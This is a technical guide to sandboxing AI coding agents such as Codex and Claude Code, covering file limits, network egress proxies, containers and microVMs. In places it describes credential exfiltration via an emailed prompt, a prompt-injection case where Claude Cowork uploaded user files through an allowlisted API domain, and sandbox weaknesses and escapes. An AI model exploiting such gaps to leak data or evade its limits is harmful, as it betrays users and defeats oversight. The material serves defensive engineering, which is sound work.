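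Codex makes all of `.git` read-only. This protects the history as well as the hooks, but it also blocks an ordinary `git commit` inside the sandbox, because committing writes to `.git`. Anthropic describes a looser rule for linked worktrees, which are extra working directories attached to one repository. Sandboxed commands can write to the shared `.git` directory, but not to its hooks or configuration. The agent can then commit without a prompt, but it could presumably also delete a branch.

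Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it uses the developer's real desktop.

### Sandboxes in other coding agents

A survey by Zhong and colleagues compared the sandboxes of six harnesses. *Harness Engineering*, a later survey by Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), compared the sandboxes of eleven by examining the source code of their July 2026 versions.

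| Harness | Zhong and colleagues | Barbaste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Landlock, on by default | Bubblewrap, Seatbelt or Windows restricted tokens |
| Cursor | Landlock, on by default | Not covered |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap, optional | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, optional |
| VS Code Copilot | Bubblewrap, optional | Not covered |
| Gemini CLI | Docker, optional | Containers, Bubblewrap, Seatbelt or Windows restricted tokens |
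| OpenCode | None | None |
| OpenHands | Not covered | Containers or remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Not covered | Containers or Bubblewrap, depending on configuration |
| Hermes | Not covered | None on the local machine; can send commands to containers or remote machines |
| Pi | Not covered | None built in; available as extensions |
| Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw | Not covered | None |

The surveys disagree about Codex because OpenAI changed its sandbox. Since version 0.115, Codex has used bubblewrap on Linux and kept Landlock only as an older fallback. OpenAI probably made the change partly to protect `.git`. Within one ruleset, a Landlock rule can only add permissions, so permission to write in the project also covers the `.git` folder inside it. Bubblewrap can mount that folder as read-only on top of the writable project.

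Even a large, well-developed product may lack a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no operating-system isolation of its own. Its developers focused on command rules and scanning text for injected instructions.

Pi's developers deliberately leave out a sandbox. They argue in the documentation that users could easily mistake a partial sandbox inside the harness for a security boundary. Their concern about false confidence is reasonable, but the argument is much weaker against limits enforced by the kernel than against limits enforced by the harness's own process. Without kernel-enforced limits, every command that Pi runs has the user's full privileges.

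### Four commands under one policy

Suppose the web shop's developer uses Codex on Linux with its default workspace-write policy. The project is in `/home/dev/shop`, and the developer refuses every request to leave the sandbox.

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `npm test` | Succeeds |
| `rm -rf ~` (delete the home directory) | Fails for most files, but empties the project |
| `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` (print a private login key) | Succeeds |
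| `rm -rf /home/dev/shop` (delete the workspace) | Deletes nearly everything except `.git` |

The voucher test runs normally because it can read Node and its libraries wherever they are installed, and it writes only to the project and `/tmp`. A test that needed a database elsewhere on the network would fail.

If the agent runs `rm -rf` on the home directory, the command tries to delete each item in turn and continues after an error. The kernel blocks it from deleting the photographs, the login keys and the other projects. But the web shop's project, where the agent was working, is also inside the home directory, and the policy allows writing there, so `rm` deletes its files. Claude Code asks for confirmation of an `rm` command aimed at the home directory, even when it approves other sandboxed commands automatically. That check only filters commands, so it can miss the same deletion done another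 way.

The command can read the login key because the policy restricts writing but barely restricts reading. With the network off, the command can't send the key anywhere itself. But the harness runs outside the sandbox, and it adds the command's output, including any output containing the key, to the prompt it sends to the company that runs the model.

The agent can delete the files in the workspace because it needs permission to change them to do its work. The project directory itself remains because removing it would require changing its read-only parent. `.git` also remains, so the developer can restore all committed code. Edits since the last commit are lost, along with files Git was told to ignore, which often include `.env`.

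The `codex sandbox` command runs any command under Codex's sandbox without involving the model. Developers can use it to check a policy, preferably by trying to create an empty file where the policy should block writes rather than by deleting anything.

### Broad reading and a writable workspace

OpenAI allows such broad read access because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project, and a stricter rule would break many ordinary tasks.

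Users of either product can narrow this access. The easiest change is to block known locations of secrets, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, but this protects only the locations someone remembered to list. Claude Code can also block the whole home directory and then allow the project again, which covers forgotten locations too. Tools installed under the home directory then stop working until the user allows them one by one. The entry that allows the project, written as `.`, has to go in the project's own settings file. In the user's general settings, `.` refers to Claude Code's configuration folder, so the agent can't read the project.

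Turning on the sandbox can remove a check on changes inside the workspace. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed shell commands change project files without a prompt, even in sessions where the built-in edit tool would have needed approval. A writable area that covers several projects saves prompts for people who work on them at once, but one bad command could damage them all. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a configuration for the company's own staff, in which agents can write anywhere in `~/development`.

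### Files that another program runs later

A sandboxed command can also cause harm by changing a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, which formats code. Many web projects keep a copy in `node_modules`, the folder for installed packages, and many editors run that copy each time the developer saves a file. An agent could add harmful code to Prettier without leaving the workspace. The next time the developer saved a file, the editor would run the altered copy outside the sandbox with full privileges. The developer may not notice the change, because Git usually ignores `node_modules`.

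Protected paths stop the best-known versions of this, such as Git hooks. They can't easily cover `node_modules`, because the agent has to write there whenever it installs a package. Project files are also hard to protect, because the agent has to edit them. If it changes the script behind `npm test`, the new script runs without the sandbox's restrictions when the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal.

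OpenAI doesn't claim the sandbox solves this, and it relies on the model's training for the rest. Developers can lower the risk by reviewing changes to scripts and reinstalling packages before running anything outside the sandbox. Widening the sandbox policy can increase the risk. Anthropic warns against allowing writes to shell settings files such as `.bashrc`, or to folders where the shell looks for programs, because other processes will run whatever the agent puts there.

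### When the sandbox doesn't start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and `socat`, which relays its network traffic. If either is missing, or if the sandbox doesn't support the operating system, by default Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. A developer at the keyboard may see the warning, but probably nobody will when the agent runs overnight on a build server. The commands will seem to work normally because nothing blocks them.

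Three settings close this gap:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first turns the sandbox on. The second keeps Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start. The third stops the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox, even with the user's approval. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for unattended work should use all three.

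Codex, by contrast, uses its bundled copy of `bwrap` if none is installed, and warns at startup if that copy can't work. Companies can set `allowed_sandbox_modes` to prevent their developers from choosing the mode without a sandbox.

A sandbox that starts properly may still have bugs. OpenAI has fixed two flaws that let commands escape Codex's sandbox, according to IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host*.

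### Settings that come with a project

A project can supply part of the sandbox policy. Claude Code reads sandbox settings from several places, including a file in the project directory, and combines the lists of allowed paths it finds. A developer who downloads a stranger's project could therefore also download entries that widen the sandbox. Other project files may contain extensions for the harness or instructions for the model. If the harness loads these files as soon as it opens the folder, they take effect before the user has decided whether to trust the project.

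Several harnesses make the decision to trust a folder a separate step. Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted. Pi loads extensions and similar configuration only from trusted folders, but it reads a project's instructions for the model whether or not the folder is trusted. When Gemini CLI runs without a user present, it also checks whether the folder is trusted before loading the `.env` file.

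Such a check helps only if people answer carefully, and they have to answer before they have seen much of the project. Companies can make part of the decision for their users. In Claude Code, an administrator can set `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` to stop user and project settings from reopening paths that the company has blocked for reading. The list of commands that run outside the sandbox, `excludedCommands`, has no such lock, so developers can always add to it.

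## Restricting network access

By default, sandboxed commands in Codex and Claude Code can read the private keys in `~/.ssh`. Egress control determines whether those commands can also send them over the network.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

To steal a secret, a process has to read it and then send it out, so blocking either step prevents the theft. File rules can miss a folder that holds a password, and they can't protect source code that the agent has to read to do its work. Restricting network access covers both cases by blocking the second step.

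Network access also lets a command download and run a program that nobody has reviewed. The file sandbox limits what that program can change but doesn't prevent it from running.

A gap in either the file limits or the network limits can undo the other. Anthropic points out that an agent without file limits could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. NVIDIA notes that settings files such as `~/.gitconfig` can contain web addresses, and that an altered address can redirect sensitive data to an attacker. Anyone who adds a writable folder, an approved domain or a command that runs outside the sandbox should therefore recheck both kinds of limit.

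### How a package download passes through the proxy

Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Suppose the web shop's agent needs a new library and runs `npm install`, which downloads packages from the public registry at `registry.npmjs.org`. In Claude Code's sandbox, this happens:

1. The operating system denies the command any direct connection to the internet. The only way out is through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
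2. `npm` asks the proxy to connect it to `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist. If it finds the name, it opens the connection. Otherwise it asks the user, or refuses if the company's settings rule out asking.
4. `npm` and the registry encrypt their traffic, and the proxy passes it along without being able to read it.
5. `npm` saves the packages in the project. If a package runs a script during installation, that script has the same network limits as `npm`.

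Step 1 makes the other steps enforceable. Without it, a program could ignore the proxy and connect directly, as was possible in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox.

The same mechanism would stop the accidental reset of the shop's production database, as long as the database's address isn't on the allowlist. If the test and production databases share a server, a rule based on the server's name can't allow one and block the other.

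Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the host name the program gives it, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to give an approved name and reach a different host. Stronger control requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic. This kind of proxy presents its own certificate to the sandboxed program, reads the request, and makes a second encrypted connection to the real server. The program has to trust that certificate, so each sandbox needs extra setup. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a service that does this automatically, with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox.

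Once a proxy can read requests, it can apply rules to each one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option to limit tasks in the company's cloud to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to fetch information. With this limit, `npm` could still download packages but couldn't publish them. The limit reduces leaks but doesn't rule them out, because the address in a GET request can contain data.

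DNS lookups can also leak data. Before connecting to a site, a computer normally sends the site's name to a DNS server to get its numerical address, and data can be hidden in that name. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted servers.

### No network, an allowlist or a prompt for each domain

The three common policies treat the package installation differently:

| Policy | What happens to `npm install`? | Main weakness |
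|---|---|---|
| No network | It fails unless the packages are already on the machine | Agents often need something from outside |
| Allowlist that includes the registry | It runs without interruption | The command can use anything else the registry offers |
| Prompt for each new domain | It runs once the user approves the registry | The result depends on the user's attention |

Blocking all network access is the safest policy and the default for Codex's local sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges that this blocks legitimate downloads as well as uploads. Codex's cloud version gets around this by running setup scripts with full internet access to install packages before the agent starts. The agent then works offline by default, and OpenAI removes the environment's secrets before it starts.

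A malicious package could run a script during the setup phase, while the internet is open and the secrets are still present. Cloudflare's example opens the network only to `github.com` and `npmjs.org`, runs `npm install`, and then refuses all further web requests. Either arrangement works well when the developer knows at the start which packages the task needs. If the agent needs another library partway through, someone has to open the network again.

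An allowlist avoids that interruption, but people tend to make it too broad. OpenAI offers a ready-made list called "Common dependencies" because finding the right domains can take trial and error. The list has about 70 entries, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. The web shop is written in JavaScript, so it doesn't need the Haskell or Perl sites on the list. Several entries also let anyone open an account and store data, so an attacker could use them to receive stolen files.

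Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty allowlist and prompts the user about each new domain, so nobody has to predict which domains a task will need. Approving a domain adds it to the list for later commands. The prompt identifies the destination, but the user still has to guess what the command will send there. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment accepted a clearly dangerous command, so it would be unwise to rely on these prompts to protect anything valuable. The prompts also don't help when nobody is there to answer them, such as overnight.

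Accepting Claude Code's offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox grants much more access than approving one domain, because it lifts all the network limits for that command.

Many organisations will want to combine allowlists, blocklists and approval prompts. NVIDIA suggests asking for approval by default, with a company blocklist that users can't override and narrow allowlists to reduce the number of prompts. OpenAI has a similar policy for its own staff's use of Codex. It allows expected destinations, blocks a few such as the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A blocklist can only supplement the other rules, because nobody could list every place a file could be sent. For unattended work, the best choice is probably to allow a short list of domains and refuse everything else without asking. Companies can enforce this in Claude Code with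 the setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

These policies may not cover the agent's other tools. Claude Code's web-fetching tool, for example, has its own domain rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that connections to remote MCP servers come from OpenAI's own service. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to that traffic.

### The credentials that left in February 2026

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of a prompt that a researcher had emailed to an employee. The result was repeatable, but every run used the same prompt, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

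Anthropic reports much better results against prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The models and attacks may well differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the source of the instructions probably explains much of the gap.

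Defences against prompt injection look for a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent is doing. In the exercise there was no mismatch, because the employee had entered the instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. A reviewing model such as the one in auto mode would have the same problem, because it treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised.

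Either file limits or egress control could have stopped the theft without anyone having to judge intent, but turning on Claude Code's sandbox might not have been enough. By default, sandboxed commands can read the Amazon credentials, and connecting to a new domain only triggers a prompt, which an employee who already trusted the email could easily have approved. Blocking the credentials folder, or using a company allowlist that users can't extend, would have taken the decision away from the employee. The company would also have had to turn off the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

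After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Those agents could now come across the instructions without any employee entering them. Staff added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that the team would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved domain

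Egress control can work exactly as designed and still let files out. An outside party reported such a case to Anthropic involving Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work. Anthropic gives no date and does not name the party, but the case appears to be the one that Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, attributed to the security company Prompt Armor on 14 January 2026, some weeks before the internal exercise.

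Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, and a proxy limits which domains they can contact. The allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs in order to use Claude. Claude followed instructions hidden in a malicious file in the user's folder and uploaded other files to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The proxy allowed the uploads because the API's domain was on the allowlist.

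Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, meaning that approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. Anthropic had approved one domain so that Cowork could use Anthropic's models, but that domain also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

Approving `github.com` so that the agent can download a library may also let it upload code to a stranger's project. When deciding whether to allow a site, the developer has to consider what a process could do there with any account, including someone else's.

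Anthropic fixed the problem by checking whose token a request carries. A token is a string that identifies an account or session to a service. Each Cowork virtual machine receives its own session token. A new proxy reads the traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with that token, so Claude can still use the service on the user's behalf but not with anyone else's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data itself.

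The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers couldn't do this check, because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program that uses the API. But code that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

A team that can't inspect tokens can leave the domain off the allowlist, supply the needed files in advance, or run a small internal service that offers only the required function. For packages, that service is often a package proxy, a company server that fetches libraries from the public registry and passes them on.

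Internal services that agents are approved to use need protection too. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems that year because their isolation was misconfigured or failed. GitLab, which sells a platform for hosting code and running agents, warns that an agent that takes over an approved service can also use that service's connections. A package proxy should therefore have its own short list of allowed destinations and receive security updates promptly.

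### Testing what an allowlist permits

A sandbox's written rules can be a poor guide to what it allows. GitLab combines network rules set by the owners of a group of projects with rules in each project's own file, and the company acknowledges that people easily misjudge how the two combine. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* also lists allowed domains that nobody can remove, including the customer's own GitLab site. If that site is the public `gitlab.com`, every sandboxed agent can reach a service where strangers have accounts.

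Docker warns that the command that displays a cloud sandbox's policy doesn't show every rule that applies. It advises users to attempt a connection from inside the sandbox and then read the log of the proxy's decisions. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a software vendor's guide, recommends doing this in a disposable environment with no production credentials. For the web shop, the tests could look like this:

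| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Result the developer wants |
|---|---|
| Install a package from the approved registry | It succeeds |
| Open a site that isn't on the allowlist | The proxy refuses and records the attempt |
| Open the same site while ignoring the proxy settings | It fails, because there is no direct route |
| Connect to the production database's address, without a password | It fails |
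| Connect to the cloud provider's metadata address | It fails |
| Upload a harmless file to an approved site, using a test account outside the company | It fails |

On rented cloud servers, programs can request information about the machine from the metadata address, often including temporary credentials. The last test checks for the weakness that affected Cowork. If the upload succeeds, the agent can also send the shop's files to that site, and the developer has to decide whether the agent needs the site enough to justify that risk.

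A connection may fail because the site is down rather than because a rule blocked it. To find out which, the developer can check the proxy's log and, for the public sites, repeat the attempt outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. They should also run the tests through each tool that can reach the network, because a rule for shell commands may not cover web fetching or MCP servers.

The tests need to run in the environment where the agent will work. On GitLab, an agent's job can run without network limits if the sandbox can't start, for example because a custom system image lacks the required software. The job may finish normally, with only a warning in its log. From version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, but GitLab says this can't guarantee full isolation when a project supplies its own image or setup script.

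After testing, the proxy's log can help the team tighten the rules. OpenAI records which connections its staff's agents make or fail to make, and uses those records to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work. The web shop's developer could use a similar log to find and remove approved domains that no task has contacted for months.

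## Containers, development containers and virtual machines

A container or virtual machine can confine the whole coding agent, including the file tools and web fetching that Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover. Designs differ mainly in how much they share with the host computer.

A container is an isolated set of processes with its own view of files and network, and it shares the host's kernel. A development container, or dev container, is a container set up for programming. A code editor connects to it, and it shares both the kernel and the project's files with the host. A virtual machine is an isolated computer implemented in software, with its own kernel. It shares the host's physical hardware and any folders the user connects to it.

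### Namespaces, gVisor and separate kernels

Linux containers use two kernel features, namespaces and control groups. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that processes normally share. A mount namespace gives a container a separate table of disks and directories, so the developer's photographs may not exist inside it. A process namespace hides the host's other programs, and a network namespace provides separate network connections. A user namespace can give a process administrator rights inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user.

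Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources the processes can use, but they don't protect any files. If the web shop's agent writes a test that keeps starting copies of itself, a control group can cap the number of processes before the laptop freezes.

A container normally starts from an image, a packaged set of files that includes the programming tools. When the voucher test saves its report, the system call takes a different route in each design:

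- In an ordinary container, it goes to the host's kernel. A malicious program that exploits a flaw in that kernel could take over the host.
- gVisor places a program called the Sentry between the container and the host's kernel. As Docker explains, the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own version of Linux's file, network and memory functions. It turns to the host's kernel only when it has to, for example to write to the disk, and then through a small set of filtered calls.
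- In a virtual machine, it goes to the machine's own kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides the simulated disk. An attacker would have to find a flaw in that program to reach the host.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) checked the kernel version inside five sandboxes. The ordinary container returned the same version as the host, gVisor returned an artificial one, and each virtual machine returned its own.

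A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware removed, so it starts in a fraction of a second. Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*).

A separate kernel does little to prevent accidents, because a mistaken `rm -rf` doesn't exploit a kernel flaw. It helps if the agent installs a malicious package, or if a capable model looks for a way around its limits. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* recommends microVMs because recent kernel flaws have let ordinary users gain administrator rights.

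### Confining the agent as well as its commands

Claude Code can run in several kinds of isolation. Anthropic compares them by what each one covers:

| Isolation | Shell commands | File tools, local MCP servers and hooks | Own kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in command sandbox | Covered | Not covered | No |
| Sandbox runtime | Covered | Covered | No |
| Container or dev container | Covered | Covered | No |
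| Virtual machine | Covered | Covered | Yes |

The hooks in this table are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments. The sandbox runtime is a separate Anthropic program that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the whole Claude Code process. It is still a research preview, but it covers the other tools without requiring the developer to build a container.

For unattended work, Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own and recommends one of the other three. Developers can also run the command sandbox inside a container, for example to keep shell commands away from files that the rest of the agent needs. But the inner sandbox must create its own namespaces, which many containers forbid. Claude Code has a setting for such containers, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, which gives up some protection. GitLab lists the same missing permission as one reason its agents' jobs can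 run without a sandbox.

### A development container step by step

Anthropic publishes an example dev container for Claude Code. It has three files: a configuration file, a recipe for the image and a firewall script. A shortened configuration for the web shop, modelled on Anthropic's, could look like this:

```json
{
  "build": { "dockerfile": "Dockerfile" },
  "runArgs": ["--cap-add=NET_ADMIN", "--cap-add=NET_RAW"],
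  "remoteUser": "node",
  "workspaceMount": "source=${localWorkspaceFolder},target=/workspace,type=bind",
  "workspaceFolder": "/workspace",
  "mounts": [
    "source=claude-config,target=/home/node/.claude,type=volume"
  ],
  "containerEnv": { "CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR": "/home/node/.claude" },
  "postStartCommand": "sudo /usr/local/bin/init-firewall.sh"
}
```

1. The developer opens the project in an editor such as VS Code and clicks "Reopen in Container". The editor reads this file, `devcontainer.json`, from the project's `.devcontainer` folder.
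2. Docker builds the image from the recipe, the `Dockerfile`. The web shop's image contains Node, Git and Claude Code, and everyone on the team gets the same tools.
3. Docker starts a container from the image and connects the folders that the configuration lists. A bind mount makes the project directory on the laptop appear as `/workspace`. Both sides use the same files, so an edit in the container changes the laptop's copy immediately. A volume, which is storage that Docker keeps when it rebuilds the container, holds Claude Code's login and settings.
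4. The firewall script blocks outgoing connections except to the destinations it lists. Changing network rules takes extra permissions, which the `runArgs` line grants.
5. The developer opens a terminal in the editor and runs `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`. The agent then works inside the container without approval prompts.

The agent runs as `node`, an account without administrator rights, and Claude Code refuses to start with this flag under the administrator account. Running as `node` also protects the firewall, because an administrator in this container could use the extra permissions to remove the rules.

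Anthropic created the example dev container so that an agent could run unattended. The container limits the damage from a wrong command, so nobody has to review each one. Anthropic still recommends dev containers only for projects the developer trusts. A malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including Claude Code's login, if it can send the data to a destination the firewall allows.

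Anthropic also offers a ready-made component that adds Claude Code to an existing dev container with a few lines of configuration. It doesn't include the firewall script, so a developer who uses it and skips the permission prompts has no egress control unless they add their own.

Anyone who can edit the repository can also change the configuration, by altering the `Dockerfile` or removing the company's settings from it. The agent can too, because the `.devcontainer` folder is part of the project it works on, and any changes it makes would take effect at the next rebuild. Developers should therefore review that folder before rebuilding. Anthropic calls the dev container a convention, since nothing prevents a developer from running Claude Code outside it.

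### One container with two sets of mounts

Suppose the web shop's developer starts with the configuration above, which mounts only the project folder from the laptop. They later miss their Git settings and cloud logins, so they add a line that mounts their home directory as `/home/node`. The image, firewall and namespaces stay the same, but the container's account now has the same access to the files in that directory as the developer, because the two accounts share a numeric user ID.

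| Action by the agent | Only the project mounted | Home directory also mounted |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | Empties the container's own home directory, including the saved Claude Code login | Deletes the developer's photographs, login keys and other projects |
| `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Fails, because the file doesn't exist | Prints the private key |
| Add a command to `~/.zshrc` | Affects only shells in the container | Runs with the developer's privileges in their next terminal on the laptop |
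| Delete everything in `/workspace` | Deletes the project and its Git history | Deletes the project and its Git history |
| Reset the production database | Fails unless the firewall allows the address | Fails unless the firewall allows the address |

If only the project is mounted, the container protects the developer's files from being read better than the default sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, which let commands read the developer's keys. If the home directory is mounted, the container protects less well against deletion, because those sandboxes block writing outside the workspace. Replacing the container with a virtual machine would not change the table if the mounts stayed the same.

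The project is at risk in both cases. Codex keeps `.git` read-only, but an ordinary bind mount makes the whole project writable, including its Git history. The developer needs a copy of the repository elsewhere.

Anthropic advises against mounting `~/.ssh` or cloud credential files into a container. If the container only needs the developer's Git settings, the developer can mount just the Git configuration file as read-only. A read-only mount is a poor way to share a key because it prevents changes but not copying.

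### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs each agent session in its own microVM on the developer's computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a wrapper, which puts an existing agent inside a secure environment because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone.

Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues for microVMs in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*. He says containers are designed to stay unchanged after they start, while an agent immediately tries to install packages and start databases. This is partly a sales argument, since developers routinely install packages in dev containers. A better reason to use microVMs is that many projects need Docker for their own tests, and the host's Docker service isn't safe to share with an agent. In Docker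 Sandboxes, each microVM has a separate Docker service, and the University of Cambridge tells its developers that an agent can't use it to control the host's containers.

The product offers three ways to handle the project:

- With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's files in place. Docker acknowledges that this leaves no boundary between those edits and the host's copy.
- In clone mode, the repository is read-only and the agent works on a private copy inside the microVM. Its changes reach the laptop only when the developer fetches them with Git.
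- Without a mount, the agent starts with none of the host's files. Docker's *Architecture* dates this option to version 0.42.0.

Clone mode looks like the best choice for unattended work on an existing project. A mistaken deletion affects only the copy, and the developer can review the changes when fetching them. The agent can still see the original folder, so it can presumably read a password in `.env`.

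### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. It chose each one partly based on what the product's users could be expected to judge.

| Product | Where code runs | What the agent can damage | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | Nothing |
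| Claude Code | The user's computer, in an optional command sandbox | The local workspace | Shell commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user connects | Nothing |

On claude.ai, the container disappears after the session and has no access to the user's computer. The agent can therefore do little damage, but it also can't work on a local project. Most of Anthropic's security work for claude.ai went into protecting its own servers and separating customers from each other.

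Claude Code's users are mostly developers, and Anthropic expects them to understand a command such as `rm -rf`. Cowork's office users shouldn't have to decide whether `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` is safe. The distinction is reasonable, though the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment judged commands badly too.

Cowork's virtual machine uses Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. It has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. At first, the only host folders it could access were the user's chosen workspace and the `.claude` settings folder. Users can connect a folder in one of three modes:

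- Read-only suits reference material, such as last year's accounts. The agent can use the files but can't change them.
- Read-write suits a folder the agent is meant to reorganise, including by deleting files.
- Read-write without deletion suits a folder where the agent should add or edit documents. It would prevent a clean-up that goes too far, though an agent could presumably still ruin a document by overwriting its contents.

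These modes depend on checking the correct path. A folder can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the software approves the link's path before working out where it leads, the agent can use the link to reach files outside the folder. Anthropic therefore resolves links first and then checks the path they lead to.

In the original version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Unlike with Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine was allowed to run a command without the limits.

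With this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, so did the agent, and the user couldn't ask Claude for help. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can now help diagnose the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs.

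Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated, and some needed programs on the host, such as a database. This is probably the larger concession, because a local MCP server now has the same access as other software the user installs, so a harmful request to it can cause damage that the virtual machine doesn't contain. Administrators decide which servers to allow.

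Developers can get a similar split for coding agents. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only approved folders and hosts.

### Comparing sandbox products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products on one Linux server with their default settings. Neither lists an affiliation with any of the products. They used six criteria:

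- how much of the host's kernel the sandbox exposes
- what information about the host leaks into it
- whether operators can add further layers of protection
- its record of published vulnerabilities
- how quickly it receives security fixes
- how thoroughly its developers test it with automatically generated inputs

They refused to combine these into an overall score because operators have different priorities. For the first criterion, they checked 14 kernel features and similar openings that past attacks had used:

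| Product | Design | Openings within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 |

Arrakis isn't necessarily weaker than an ordinary container. An attacker who reaches an opening may not be able to exploit it, and one who takes over a microVM's kernel still has to get past the virtual machine monitor. The spread among the three microVMs does show that the "microVM" label alone is a poor guide to how well a product is configured.

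The findings on security fixes are more useful to a buyer. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually released fixes on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version. E2B's default version for self-hosting customers hadn't changed in 399 days. Microsandbox's underlying software had no published vulnerabilities, but that record could mislead a buyer because the software also had no continuous automated testing or academic study that might have found some.

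The study covers code that an operator runs on its own server, so its findings apply less to a developer's laptop. Prasakis compared five microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 features covering file sharing, networking and setup. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and ran the tests alone, and a pass means only that a feature exists, so the tie at the top deserves little weight.

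In *AI Insight #5*, TNG Technology Consulting reports testing four sandboxes, including Claude Code's and two of its own, against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, but all four were better than no sandbox.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a proposed standard that scores seven layers separately, including isolation from the host, file access, network access and credentials. This is a sensible way to compare products, because a strong virtual machine can't make up for careless handling of keys. Docker Sandboxes had a flaw of this kind, which was fixed in November 2026. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, it could expose API keys without any escape from the microVM.

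### What strong isolation costs

The faster designs add little start-up delay, and a developer waits for it only once per session. The company Pillar Security gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for a Daytona container and 150 for an E2B microVM. A full virtual machine takes longer to start.

Setting up the environment takes much more effort, which is partly why OpenAI doesn't run Codex's commands in a container. Prasakis surveyed 33 people who had used an isolated environment for coding agents. Eight complained about setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four said the environment was slow.

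Some of these problems would affect the web shop's developer on the first day. If the agent starts the shop's website inside a microVM, the developer's browser can't open it until someone forwards the network port. Three of the five products Prasakis tested require users to name the port before the sandbox starts. None of the five notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed on the host, so a development server that relies on such notifications wouldn't reload the page after an edit. Developers also can't test a native Mac application in a Linux microVM.

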